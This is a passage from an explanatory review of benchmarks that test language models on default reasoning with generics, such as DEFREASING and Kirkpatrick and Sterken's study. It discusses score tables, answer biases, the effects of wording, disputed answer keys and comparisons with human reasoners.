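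Only this last case formally removes the conclusion. Before the new evidence, the Wumox inherits sleeping in trees from cats. Afterwards, the fact about cheetahs takes precedence because it is more specific, and the Wumox inherits not sleeping in trees. In the one-step version, nothing indicates that the Wumox is a cheetah, so the conclusion stands, though perhaps with less confidence, as it did for the Yeb and the dehorned sheep.

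### Why other subkinds can affect confidence

A short calculation shows how leopards and cheetahs can be evidence about a Wumox. Suppose that someone hears "cats sleep in trees" and considers it equally likely that 60% or 90% of the kinds of cat do so. The probability that Wumoxes do is then 75%. On learning that leopards sleep in trees, this person should raise the probability of the 90% figure from 0.5 to

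0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

The probability for Wumoxes becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If the person instead learns that cheetahs do not sleep in trees, the probability of the 90% figure falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and the probability for Wumoxes falls to 0.66.

The exception lowers the probability by nine points, while the supporting subkind raises it by only three. In general, if every subkind starts with the same probability p of having the property, the drop is p / (1 − p) times as large as the rise, or 19 times as large when p is 0.95. Someone who was already nearly sure might reasonably answer "no impact" for the leopards and "less likely" for the cheetahs.

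### Scores by kind of evidence

Allaway and McKeown tested 12 instruction-tuned models. Seven are versions of the 2023 models that Leidinger and colleagues tested. The other five are GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and four models from 2024: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. To limit costs, they ran the three OpenAI models only on the 200 generics for which they had found an irrelevant animal. These generics give 2,586 questions.

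They asked each question in three wordings and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of the time that four of the models gave the expected answer. "GPT-4" refers to GPT-4 Turbo.

| Evidence | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting subkind, one step | 99.9 | 71.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Supporting subkind, two steps | 99.9 | 74.7 | 13.1 | 10.8 |
| Different animal with the property | 93.6 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
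| Exception, one step | 94.2 | 86.6 | 77.5 | 98.6 |
| Exception, two steps | 100.0 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 99.4 |
| Different animal without the property | 0.0 | 48.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Another property | 2.1 | 49.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |

Llama 3 recognized almost all of the supporting subkinds but almost none of the irrelevant evidence. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did the reverse. All three did well on exceptions.

The main overall score is macro-F1. For each of the three answers,

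F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of times the model correctly gave that answer, FP the number of times it gave the answer wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given the answer but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the three values, so each answer counts equally, however many questions it applies to. The best score was Llama 3's, at about 0.64.

### How answer bias produces these scores

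An answer bias is a tendency to give or avoid a particular answer regardless of the question. A model that never answered "no impact" but got every other question right would have an accuracy of 91%, because "no impact" is the expected answer to only 8,429 of the 94,671 questions. But its F1 for "no impact" would be zero, which would limit its macro-F1 to about 0.64. Llama 3 had an accuracy of 89% and a macro-F1 of 0.64, which is about the highest macro-F1 possible for a model that never identifies evidence as irrelevant.

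A model that answered "no impact" whenever it should answer "more likely", and got everything else right, would have an accuracy of 54% and a macro-F1 of 0.50 on the smaller set of questions. Averaged across wordings, GPT-4 scored 52% and 0.50, and GPT-4o scored 55% and 0.52. Allaway and McKeown's main table instead gives macro-F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.40, which are inconsistent with their results for the separate kinds of evidence. Both models answered "no impact" to about 60% of the questions, although it was the expected answer to only 23%.

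Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because "no impact" is the expected answer much more often in the smaller one. The second imaginary model would score only 0.42 on the full dataset.

A bias can also make a model look better at a task than it is. GPT-4's perfect score on dogs is less impressive because it also answered "no impact" for koalas. But GPT-4 did distinguish dogs from cheetahs. Both are presented as animals that do not sleep in trees, and the difference is that cheetahs are cats. GPT-4 answered "less likely" for most of the exceptions and none of the irrelevant animals, so it must have used the category link.

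Llama 3's answers about other animals, by contrast, fit a rule that ignores category links. Under this rule, the conclusion is more likely if any animal has the property and less likely if any animal lacks it. Like Llama 3, the rule gives the expected answers for leopards, koalas and cheetahs but fails for dogs. Llama 3, the model with the best score, may therefore not have used information about which animals were cats.

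### The effect of wording

Results varied widely between the three wordings, which the averages do not show. One wording was an everyday question about how likely the model was to believe the conclusion. Another was a question in logical terms about whether the evidence "strengthens" or "weakens" the conclusion. For real supporting subkinds in one step, Llama 3.1 gave the expected answer 95% of the time with the everyday wording and 0.1% with the logical one. Its average of about 63% on supporting subkinds does not reflect its behaviour with any of the wordings.

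With the logical wording, Llama 2 got every irrelevant item right but scored no higher than 14% on any other kind of question, evidently because it answered "no impact" to almost everything. These biases therefore depend on the wording as well as the model.

The remaining wording added "Let's think step by step" to the everyday version but also required models to answer with only one of the three labels. Allaway and McKeown also limited every response to ten tokens. The models had no room to write out steps, so this wording could not test whether writing them out would help.

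Allaway and McKeown also suspected that some models were reacting to the word "not". The evidence about koalas contains the word ("koalas are not cats") even though koalas sleep in trees. For Starling, with two of the wordings, the correlation between "not" in the evidence and a mistaken "less likely" answer was 0.77. Since "not" appears in these questions only when the evidence concerns a different animal, the correlation doesn't show whether Starling reacted to the word or treated koalas as evidence against the conclusion.

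### Real and invented subkinds

The Wumox is always invented, but the animal in the added evidence may be real or invented. For example, a question might use "Dofiks" in place of cheetahs. If a model relies on knowledge about real animals, its accuracy should differ between the two versions.

Averaged over the 12 models, the differences were mostly under three points. The largest was on one-step exceptions, where models did about eight points worse with real subkinds. GPT-4 answered "less likely" for 95% of the invented exceptions but only 60% of the real ones. Mixtral did 27 points better with real subkinds on two-step exceptions, and 20 points better with real animals when the evidence was irrelevant.

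Allaway and McKeown take such differences as a sign that some models rely on knowledge of the world instead of reasoning from the premises. That may be unfair to GPT-4, because many of the real "subkinds" in the collection are animals in special circumstances, such as moose that have lost their teeth. Anyone who knows what losing teeth means can see that these moose are weak evidence about whether moose in general have teeth, or whether a Wumox that is a moose does. If the exception is a Dofik, the reader has no such reason to dismiss it.

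### What people answered

Two natural language processing researchers, both familiar with generics, checked a sample of 390 questions, made up of all 13 versions for each of 30 generics. Each researcher answered the questions for 20 generics, so both answered those for ten. On these shared questions they agreed with each other 82% of the time, and on average they agreed with the dataset's labels 79% of the time.

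The annotators disagreed mostly about real exceptions and real animals from outside the category. On one-step exceptions with real subkinds, the two gave the same answer to only 20% of the shared questions. The first annotator always agreed with the label, and the second agreed a quarter of the time. On the two-step versions, the first annotator's agreement with the labels fell to 45% and the second's rose to 95%.

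Allaway and McKeown suggest two reasons for rejecting these labels, and both apply to the toothless moose. In the one-step question, losing teeth is a special circumstance, so it need not affect a conclusion about another moose. In the two-step question, the Wumox is itself a moose that has lost its teeth, so the added evidence that such moose have no teeth is redundant, and one could answer that it has no impact. The two annotators may have applied different principles, and neither seems unreasonable.

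For animals outside the category, relevance was part of the problem. The annotators could accept that seagulls having wings supports the conclusion that a kind of hawk has wings, but weasels eating rabbits is poor evidence that a kind of hawk eats rabbits. When the other animal was invented, the annotators treated it as irrelevant. They agreed with each other every time but never with the label.

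Two specialists are too few to establish how people in general reason, and it would help to know how readers unfamiliar with generics answer. But the two unanimously rejected a label that covers 8,217 questions, which is a good reason to doubt it. Allaway and McKeown changed the label on these questions to "no impact" and recalculated the scores. Llama 3's macro-F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.60, and Zephyr took first place with 0.70. GPT-4's accuracy with the everyday wording rose from 56% to 64%.

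### The labels in a logic without degrees

The default logics and inheritance networks described earlier don't assign degrees of strength to conclusions. "Wumoxes sleep in trees" already follows from the first two premises, so adding the premise that leopards sleep in trees doesn't change the conclusion, and "no impact" is a defensible answer.

The same is true of one-step exceptions, which leave the conclusion about Wumoxes in place. The table compares the published labels with this standard and gives the two annotators' average agreement with the labels.

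| Evidence | Published label | Logic without degrees | Agreement with label, real animals | Agreement with label, invented animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting subkind, one step | More likely | No impact | 88% | 100% |
| Supporting subkind, two steps | More likely | No impact | 95% | 100% |
| Different animal with the property | More likely | No impact | 30% | 0% |
| Exception, one step | Less likely | No impact | 63% | 100% |
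| Exception, two steps | Less likely | Conclusion removed | 70% | 100% |
| Different animal without the property | No impact | No impact | 100% | 100% |
| Another property | No impact | No impact | 85% | not applicable |

A reasoner that followed such a logic perfectly, and answered "less likely" when the conclusion was removed, would match only 27% of the published labels in the full dataset. Its macro-F1 would be 0.29, well below Llama 3's. If the logic were the answer key instead, GPT-4 and GPT-4o would get roughly three quarters of their questions right, and Llama 3 about a fifth.

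This does not make the published labels wrong. In the everyday wording, the question is how likely the model is to believe the conclusion, which is a matter of degree, and both annotators usually considered supporting subkinds to be evidence. The logical wording is more awkward. The model is told that the premises entail the conclusion and then asked whether more evidence strengthens it, which is impossible if "entails" has its strict meaning.

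GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not fit the logic either, because they usually answered "less likely" to one-step exceptions. Their answers fit the earlier calculation better. If a model were already nearly certain about the Wumox, the leopards would raise its confidence only slightly, while the cheetahs would lower it more. Asking for a probability before and after the evidence would test this explanation by distinguishing a small increase from no change.

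The headline score of 0.64 is therefore a poor summary of how well these models handle defeasible conclusions. It depends on giving irrelevant evidence a third of the weight, on counting evidence about koalas as support for a claim about cats, and on expecting a change of confidence where several formal theories predict none. The results on two-step exceptions are easier to interpret, because the logic and the labels agree that the new evidence counts against the conclusion. Eight of the twelve models gave the expected answer to at least 88% of these questions, but the questions are among the easiest in the dataset, because the added evidence states outright that the Wumox's own kind lacks the property.

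### Later tests and a competing answer key

There seem to be no published DEFREASING results for the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, report results for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with its thinking mode on, so that it could reason at length before answering. It scored 70.0% on 2,392 of the questions:

- 99.7% on exceptions
- 99.2% on different animals without the property
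- 98.9% on different animals with the property
- 92.9% on other properties
- 5.4% on supporting subkinds

The 98.9% result is surprising, because a model that does not treat leopards as supporting evidence should not treat koalas as supporting evidence either. The test probably counted "no impact" as the right answer for these animals. With the original label, the model's overall accuracy would have been about 55%, the same as GPT-4o's. Qwen3.5-4B had plenty of tokens for reasoning, so the ten-token limit is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave so little weight to supporting subkinds.

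Deveci and colleagues then trained the model on problems that required it to work out or change which arguments succeed under formal rules. Its success on new problems of this type rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, but its DEFREASING score barely moved, from 70.0% to 70.2%. Across 12 combinations of model and settings, those that did better on the formal problems tended to do slightly worse on DEFREASING (a rank correlation of −0.38). Twelve combinations are too few to be confident of that trend, but it is what one would expect if models that are better at formal reasoning are more inclined to answer "no impact" to supporting evidence.

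*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) criticizes fixed datasets, including DEFREASING, because they may soon become too easy as models improve. It also criticizes them for reporting overall accuracy without showing why a model fails, though this is less true of DEFREASING, which separates its results by kind of evidence. The paper's alternative generates new conversations about invented things and reveals one fact at a time. After each fact, the model classifies a conclusion as holding, not holding or unknown.

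DERELAB takes its answer key for inheritance questions from the sceptical theory of Horty, Thomason and Touretzky. Under this key, an exception in one branch of a hierarchy should not change a conclusion about another branch, or even a model's confidence in it. That contradicts DEFREASING's label for one-step exceptions. GPT-5.1 (2025), one of the newer models, wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of these irrelevant facts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so after 36%.

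DERELAB also tests whether a model that recognizes evidence against a conclusion then gives up that conclusion, which DEFREASING does not test. In conversations about chains of default rules, when a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5-mini (2025) had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time but withdrew the conclusion only 20% of the time. In the inheritance conversations, which did not ask for such labels, it almost always withdrew the conclusion when it should have.

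## Default reasoning patterns put to 28 models

The questions in DEFREASING are about how new evidence should change someone's confidence in a conclusion, which is partly why its labels are open to dispute. The older logics deal with the simpler question of whether a conclusion follows by default from the premises. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) put this simpler question to 28 models from 2023 and 2024, using 20 patterns of inference with generics, many of them from Lifschitz's benchmark problems.

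In one prompt, the premises are "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", and the question is whether we can "defeasibly infer" that David has a tail. The only allowed answers are "yes" and "no". Each pattern has 20 questions like this about real kinds and 20 about invented ones, such as zarpies, which live in the ocean. The prompt states the kind's property and which individual belongs to the kind, so a model does not need to know anything about dogs or zarpies.

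### The patterns that involve inheritance

The last column shows which patterns count towards the main score, which covers only those that Kirkpatrick and Sterken consider uncontroversial.

| Pattern | Premises | Conclusion | Expected answer | In main score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible modus ponens | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | Yes | Yes |
| Defeated modus ponens | The same, but Tweety does not fly. | Tweety flies. | No | Yes |
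| Penguin principle | Birds fly. Penguins don't. All penguins are birds. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety does not fly. | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Sparrows are birds. Birds fly. | Sparrows fly. | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | Dogs are hairy and have four legs. Fido is a three-legged dog. | Fido is hairy. | Yes | Yes |
| Linear inheritance | Animals do not fly. Birds are animals that do. Ostriches are birds that do not. | Birds other than ostriches fly, and animals other than birds do not. | Yes | No |
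| Tree-structured inheritance | The same, but bats are also animals that fly. | Birds other than ostriches fly, and animals other than birds and bats do not. | Yes | No |
| One-step multiple inheritance | Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not. | Quakers who are not Republicans are pacifists. | Yes | Yes |
| The same, negative version | The same. | Quakers who are Republicans are pacifists. | No | Yes |
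| Multiple inheritance | Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are hawks. Both pacifists and hawks are politically active. Pacifists are not hawks. | Quakers who are not Republicans are pacifists, and all four groups are politically active. | Yes | No |

A model can answer the penguin principle pattern without weighing one default against the other, because the premises state that penguins don't fly and that Tweety is a penguin. A model that accepted both that Tweety flies and that Tweety doesn't, much as Reiter's normal rules produce two extensions, would get full marks on this pattern. A stricter test would include the question of whether Tweety flies.

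Independence is more controversial than its place in the main score implies. Rational closure leaves open whether a three-legged dog is hairy, for the same reason that it leaves open whether penguins have feathers. Under lexicographic closure, it follows that the dog is hairy. This pattern comes closer than any other in the main score to testing for the drowning problem, but Fido is an exceptional individual, and no pattern tests whether an exceptional subkind keeps its category's other properties.

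### Accuracy on the 15 uncontroversial patterns

The table gives results for 11 of the 28 models. The first column of figures shows accuracy when the model answered immediately. The other columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt included worked examples or an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Accuracy | Change with worked examples | Change with step-by-step thinking |
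|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −6.8 | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | +2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7% | +2.3 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0% | −0.7 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9% | −4.0 | −18.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 79.9% | +2.8 | −41.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +16.3 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | +28.7 | +2.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.8% | +25.1 | +5.5 |
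| Code Llama 34B | 6.5% | +13.8 | +62.8 |

Seven models scored above 90% and another 11 scored between 78% and 90%. Seven were close to the 50% that random guessing would give, and the three Code Llama models were far below it.

Besides random guessing, another useful baseline is a model that always answers "yes". It would score 80% if the patterns count equally, because the expected answer is "no" for only three of the 15: the defeated inference, the Nixon diamond and the question about Quakers who are Republicans. Llama 2 13B scored 79.9%, as did Llama 2 7B with worked examples. The totals alone can't show whether these models mostly said "yes", but they are weak evidence of default reasoning. A score above 90% is more informative, because it requires correct answers to at least half of the "no" questions.

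A model can have a very high total score and still do poorly on one pattern. If it guessed on one pattern and got the other 14 entirely right, it would score 96.7%, slightly more than Claude 3 Opus. Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that Claude 3 Opus had trouble with one pattern, in which another member of the category is an exception.

The models responded similarly to real and invented kinds. Their rates of answering "yes" to the two sets of questions had a correlation of 0.95, which suggests that they relied more on the form of the argument than on what they knew about dogs. But when Kirkpatrick and Sterken repeated the calculation on random samples, the average correlation was only about 0.72, even with 20 questions per pattern, as many as in the full set. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the match may be looser than 0.95 suggests.

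The order of the premises also affected accuracy, although it doesn't change which conclusions follow from them. On transitivity, Code Llama 13B's accuracy rose from 0% to about 80% when the order was reversed.

### When another member is an exception

Kirkpatrick and Sterken give average results across all 28 models for eight patterns, including several variations on defeasible modus ponens that should not change the answer. Results for the penguin principle, transitivity and independence appear only in charts of individual models.

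| Added to the premises | Models that still drew the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5% |
| An irrelevant fact about the individual (Tweety is a sparrow) | 75.8% |
| An irrelevant default (whales swim) | 73.0% |
| Another individual might be an exception | 62.1% |
| Another individual is an exception, and this one has an irrelevant property | 60.6% |
| Another individual is an exception | 59.2% |

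When the prompt said that Chuck is a dog without a tail, the models were much less likely to conclude that David has one. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded similarly to the dehorned sheep, but the questions here also include irrelevant facts for comparison. Irrelevant additions lowered the average by 5 to 8 points and a definite exception lowered it by about 20, so adding a premise cannot alone explain the drop. The questions with exceptions are longer and most contain a negation, but Kirkpatrick and Sterken found no consistent effect of length or negation across the patterns.

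The averages hide large differences between models. Most of the newer and larger models handled the exception well, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored far below chance and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored about 50%.

How the models compare with one another also depends on the word "defeasibly". For the question about Chuck and David, replacing "defeasibly infer" with "defeasibly conclude" hardly changed the comparison (a correlation of 0.99), but replacing it with "reasonably infer" changed it much more (0.47). Most people would say "reasonably infer", and a model that does well with the technical term may not do well with the ordinary one.

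### "Defeasibly infer", "deductively follow" and "all"

To find out whether models distinguish generics from statements with "all", Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested each of the eight patterns in three versions:

- **Defeasible:** Dogs have a tail. Can we defeasibly infer that David does?
- **Deductive with a generic:** Dogs have a tail. Does it deductively follow that David does?
- **Deductive with "all":** All dogs have a tail. Does it deductively follow that David does?

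The expected answers are "yes", "no" and "yes", since a generic supports only a defeasible conclusion. For defeasible modus ponens, average accuracy was 80.5%, 25.1% and 74.8%. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so they answered "yes" to the deductive question 74.9% of the time with a generic and 74.8% of the time with "all". Changing the premise from "dogs" to "all dogs" therefore made almost no difference on average.

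Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that models may not recognize the difference between defeasible and deductive inference, or that they may treat generics as universals, in which case the conclusion would follow deductively. They also raise the possibility that some models tend to answer "yes" whether or not the inference is valid. Converting the reported accuracy figures into rates of "yes" makes these explanations easier to compare.

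| Pattern | "Yes" to defeasible | "Yes" to deductive with a generic | "Yes" to deductive with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 80.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| With an irrelevant fact | 75.8% | 68.8% | 67.7% |
| With an irrelevant default | 73.0% | 69.9% | 65.4% |
| With another individual as an exception | 59.2% | 38.8% | 29.9% |
| With this individual as an exception | 13.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

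When the premises stated that Tweety does not fly, the models nearly always rejected the conclusion that Tweety flies (last row), so they were not answering "yes" regardless of the premises. But they could have been following a rule such as "say yes unless the premises mention an exception", and these five patterns could not distinguish such a rule from an understanding of what follows. A better test would include invalid arguments that contain no exception. For example, "Dogs have a tail" and "David has a tail" do not imply that David is a dog, either by default or deductively.

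In the fourth row, with Chuck as an exception, the models accepted the defeasible inference 20 points more often than the deductive one. Many of them apparently distinguished the two questions once the premises showed that the generalization has exceptions. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that models ignore the type of inference. It also fits the earlier explanation of GPT-4's answers about Yebs, that a model may read a generic as a universal until it encounters an exception.

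Kirkpatrick and Sterken rely mainly on correlations between models' scores. Models that did better on the defeasible version of modus ponens tended to do worse on the deductive version with a generic (r = −0.68). They take results like this as evidence that models fail to distinguish the two versions. But the correlation can be negative even if every model does distinguish them. Suppose one model answers "yes" to 90% of the defeasible questions and 70% of the deductive ones, and another to 60% and 40%. Both models distinguish the two versions, since they say "yes" less often to the deductive questions. But the correct answer is "yes" to the defeasible questions and "no" to the deductive ones, so the first model scores 90% and 30%, the second scores 60% on each, and the correlation is negative. The averages are better evidence, and they show a distinction that is small in simple cases and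 larger when there is an exception.

The expected answers for "all" are also a problem when the premises include an exception. If all dogs have tails and Chuck is a dog without one, the premises contradict each other, so every conclusion follows and the expected answer is "yes". A model that answers "no" may be treating the universal premise as false, which is not a failure to understand "all". The 29.9% in the table should therefore not count against the models the way the results without an exception do.

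### Thinking step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before answering. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 points when it was used. Fourteen did worse, and the four that did better included both versions of GPT-4o.

Three models from 2023 account for about half of the average fall. Yi 34B lost 33 points, and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 each lost about 41. The other 15 models lost an average of 5.6 points.

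Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the incorrect responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash and found four kinds of error. Models treated generics as universals, reasoned deductively when the question was about defeasible inference, relied too much on frequencies, or wrote sensible reasoning steps but gave an answer that did not fit them.

In one problem, Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that hummingbirds drink nectar but Frank the hummingbird doesn't, and was asked whether it follows defeasibly that Henry, another hummingbird, does. The model wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar, which was the expected conclusion, but then answered "no" because the inference could turn out to be false. It misunderstood the word "defeasibly", which allows for that possibility.

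Another printed example is less convincing. GPT-4 misread the generic "Snerfs are happy" as a claim about all snerfs, but it still gave the expected answer, "no", so the example doesn't show a loss of accuracy.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken offer two compatible explanations for the overall fall. Writing out the reasoning may lead a model to overanalyse an inference it handles well when answering immediately, as deliberation sometimes does in people. It may also expose an existing poor grasp of generics and defeasibility. The fall could also reflect greater caution, since 12 of the 15 patterns call for "yes" and a more cautious model will tend to score lower even if its understanding is unchanged. Separate results for the "yes" and "no" questions would show how much this matters, because accuracy on the "no" questions should rise if caution is the main cause.

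### How people answer the same problems

Kirkpatrick and Sterken score the models against experts' judgments in the literature, not against the answers of ordinary people, who often resist the same inferences. In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) gave 80 psychology students everyday versions of Lifschitz's first four problems. In one, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the students had to say where the Black & Decker drill is. The benchmark answer is the cabinet, because one misplaced drill is no reason to think another is misplaced.

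Across the four problems, the students gave the benchmark answer 58.5% of the time. They said the object would be like the exception 10.0% of the time, that they couldn't tell 17.6% of the time, and something else otherwise. The models averaged between 59% and 62% on the three closest patterns, but the figures are not directly comparable because the students could write any answer.

Similarity to the exception made a large difference. Students gave the benchmark answer 76.0% of the time when the problem mentioned no shared features and said only where the exceptional object was not. The rate fell to 45.0% when the problem listed shared features and said where the exceptional object was.

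Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, tested which similarities to a known exception affect whether people apply a default. In one story, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is kept elsewhere, and participants had to say where another journal is. They applied the default in 70% of cases when the problem mentioned no shared features, and in 54% when the objects shared superficial ones, such as the colour of the journals' covers. The figure was 45% when the shared features could explain the exception, such as both journals being expensive and often stolen.

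This caution seems reasonable, because if theft is the reason for moving one journal, it may well be a reason for moving the other. The formal theories do not allow for this, because they treat each known exception as irrelevant to other cases. But in the questions put to the models, Chuck and David have no stated features in common besides being dogs, so the most comparable human figures are the 76% and 70% from problems with no stated shared features.

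The students were also less willing to apply the default in the problem with two defaults, where each block is an exception to one of them. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people may expect something unusual in one respect to be unusual in others. Someone who reasons this way would be less sure that a three-legged dog is hairy. That conclusion also does not follow under rational closure, though for formal reasons, but doubting it counts as a mistake in the answer key for independence.

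Participants in an early pilot study generally let subkinds inherit default properties, as the benchmarks require. A later study, *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning*, supported at least limited transitivity, but not the theories' predictions about negative information and specificity, on which the penguin principle depends.

It is debatable whether human answers should set the standard. In *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default*, Pelletier and Elio (1997) point out that AI researchers justify their theories by people's skill at default reasoning but use no evidence about how people do it. In their 1996 paper, they argue that an artificial agent should aim to reproduce the default conclusions people draw. But people may want machines to draw different conclusions from their own. Half of the students in the 1993 study had to say what a robot should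 conclude, and on two of the four problems they chose "can't tell" more often than those who answered for themselves.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

Kirkpatrick and Sterken recommend testing newer models, such as OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, but no one seems to have published results for these models on the same questions. The effect of step-by-step thinking would be especially interesting because many newer models reason at length before answering.

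Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, tested eleven models on the reverse problem. The models received a default and data that violate it, and had to find a rule that identifies the exceptions. Each default has the form

φ(x) and not Ab(x) → ψ(x),

which means that anything with property φ also has property ψ unless it is abnormal. The model has to write a formula that defines "abnormal".

Suppose the default is that birds fly, and the data describe the birds on several islands. One island has ten birds, and all except two penguins fly. The rule "birds with flippers are abnormal" would cover only the penguins. "Birds that eat fish are abnormal" might also cover a pelican that flies, which would be an unnecessary exception. "All birds are abnormal" would be consistent with the data, but the default would then apply to no birds.

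The real problems use abstract properties and relations in place of birds and flippers. Each of the 600 problems has several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, and one rule has to work in all of them. A program called Z3 checks each rule and counts how many objects the rule marks as abnormal beyond the minimum needed. Five more worlds per problem, which the model does not see, test whether the rule generalizes. The table gives results for seven of the models, which Batzoglou tested between January and March 2026. Formula size is the number of symbols and operations in the rule, averaged over valid rules.

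| Model | Rule works in the given worlds | Extra exceptions per world | Formula size | Rule works in the new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 12.3 | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 1.25 | 22.0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8% |
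| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19.0% |

GPT-4o did well on the default reasoning questions of 2025 but solved only a fifth of these problems. Applying a default to a named individual is evidently much easier than working out a general rule for its exceptions. The newer models did far better. Batzoglou tested those with a thinking mode only with it turned on, so the results do not show how much it helped.

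GPT-5.4 marked the fewest unnecessary exceptions, but its long formulas seldom worked in new worlds. Batzoglou attributes this to formulas that list special cases to fit the given data. Across models, 85% of formulas no longer than the one used to generate the problem still worked in new worlds, compared with 28% of longer formulas.

The count of extra exceptions somewhat overstates the models' shortcomings. The minimum comes from choosing the exceptions separately in each world, while a model must use one rule for all of them, and there may be no single rule that reaches the minimum. ABD also has no hierarchy of categories, so it does not test whether a model passes properties from one category to another.

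In some problems, certain facts are unknown, and the rule has to work however those facts turn out. In these problems, Claude Opus 4.6 found a rule for 99% of the given sets of worlds, but its rules worked in the new worlds only 49% of the time, compared with 87% when all the facts were known.
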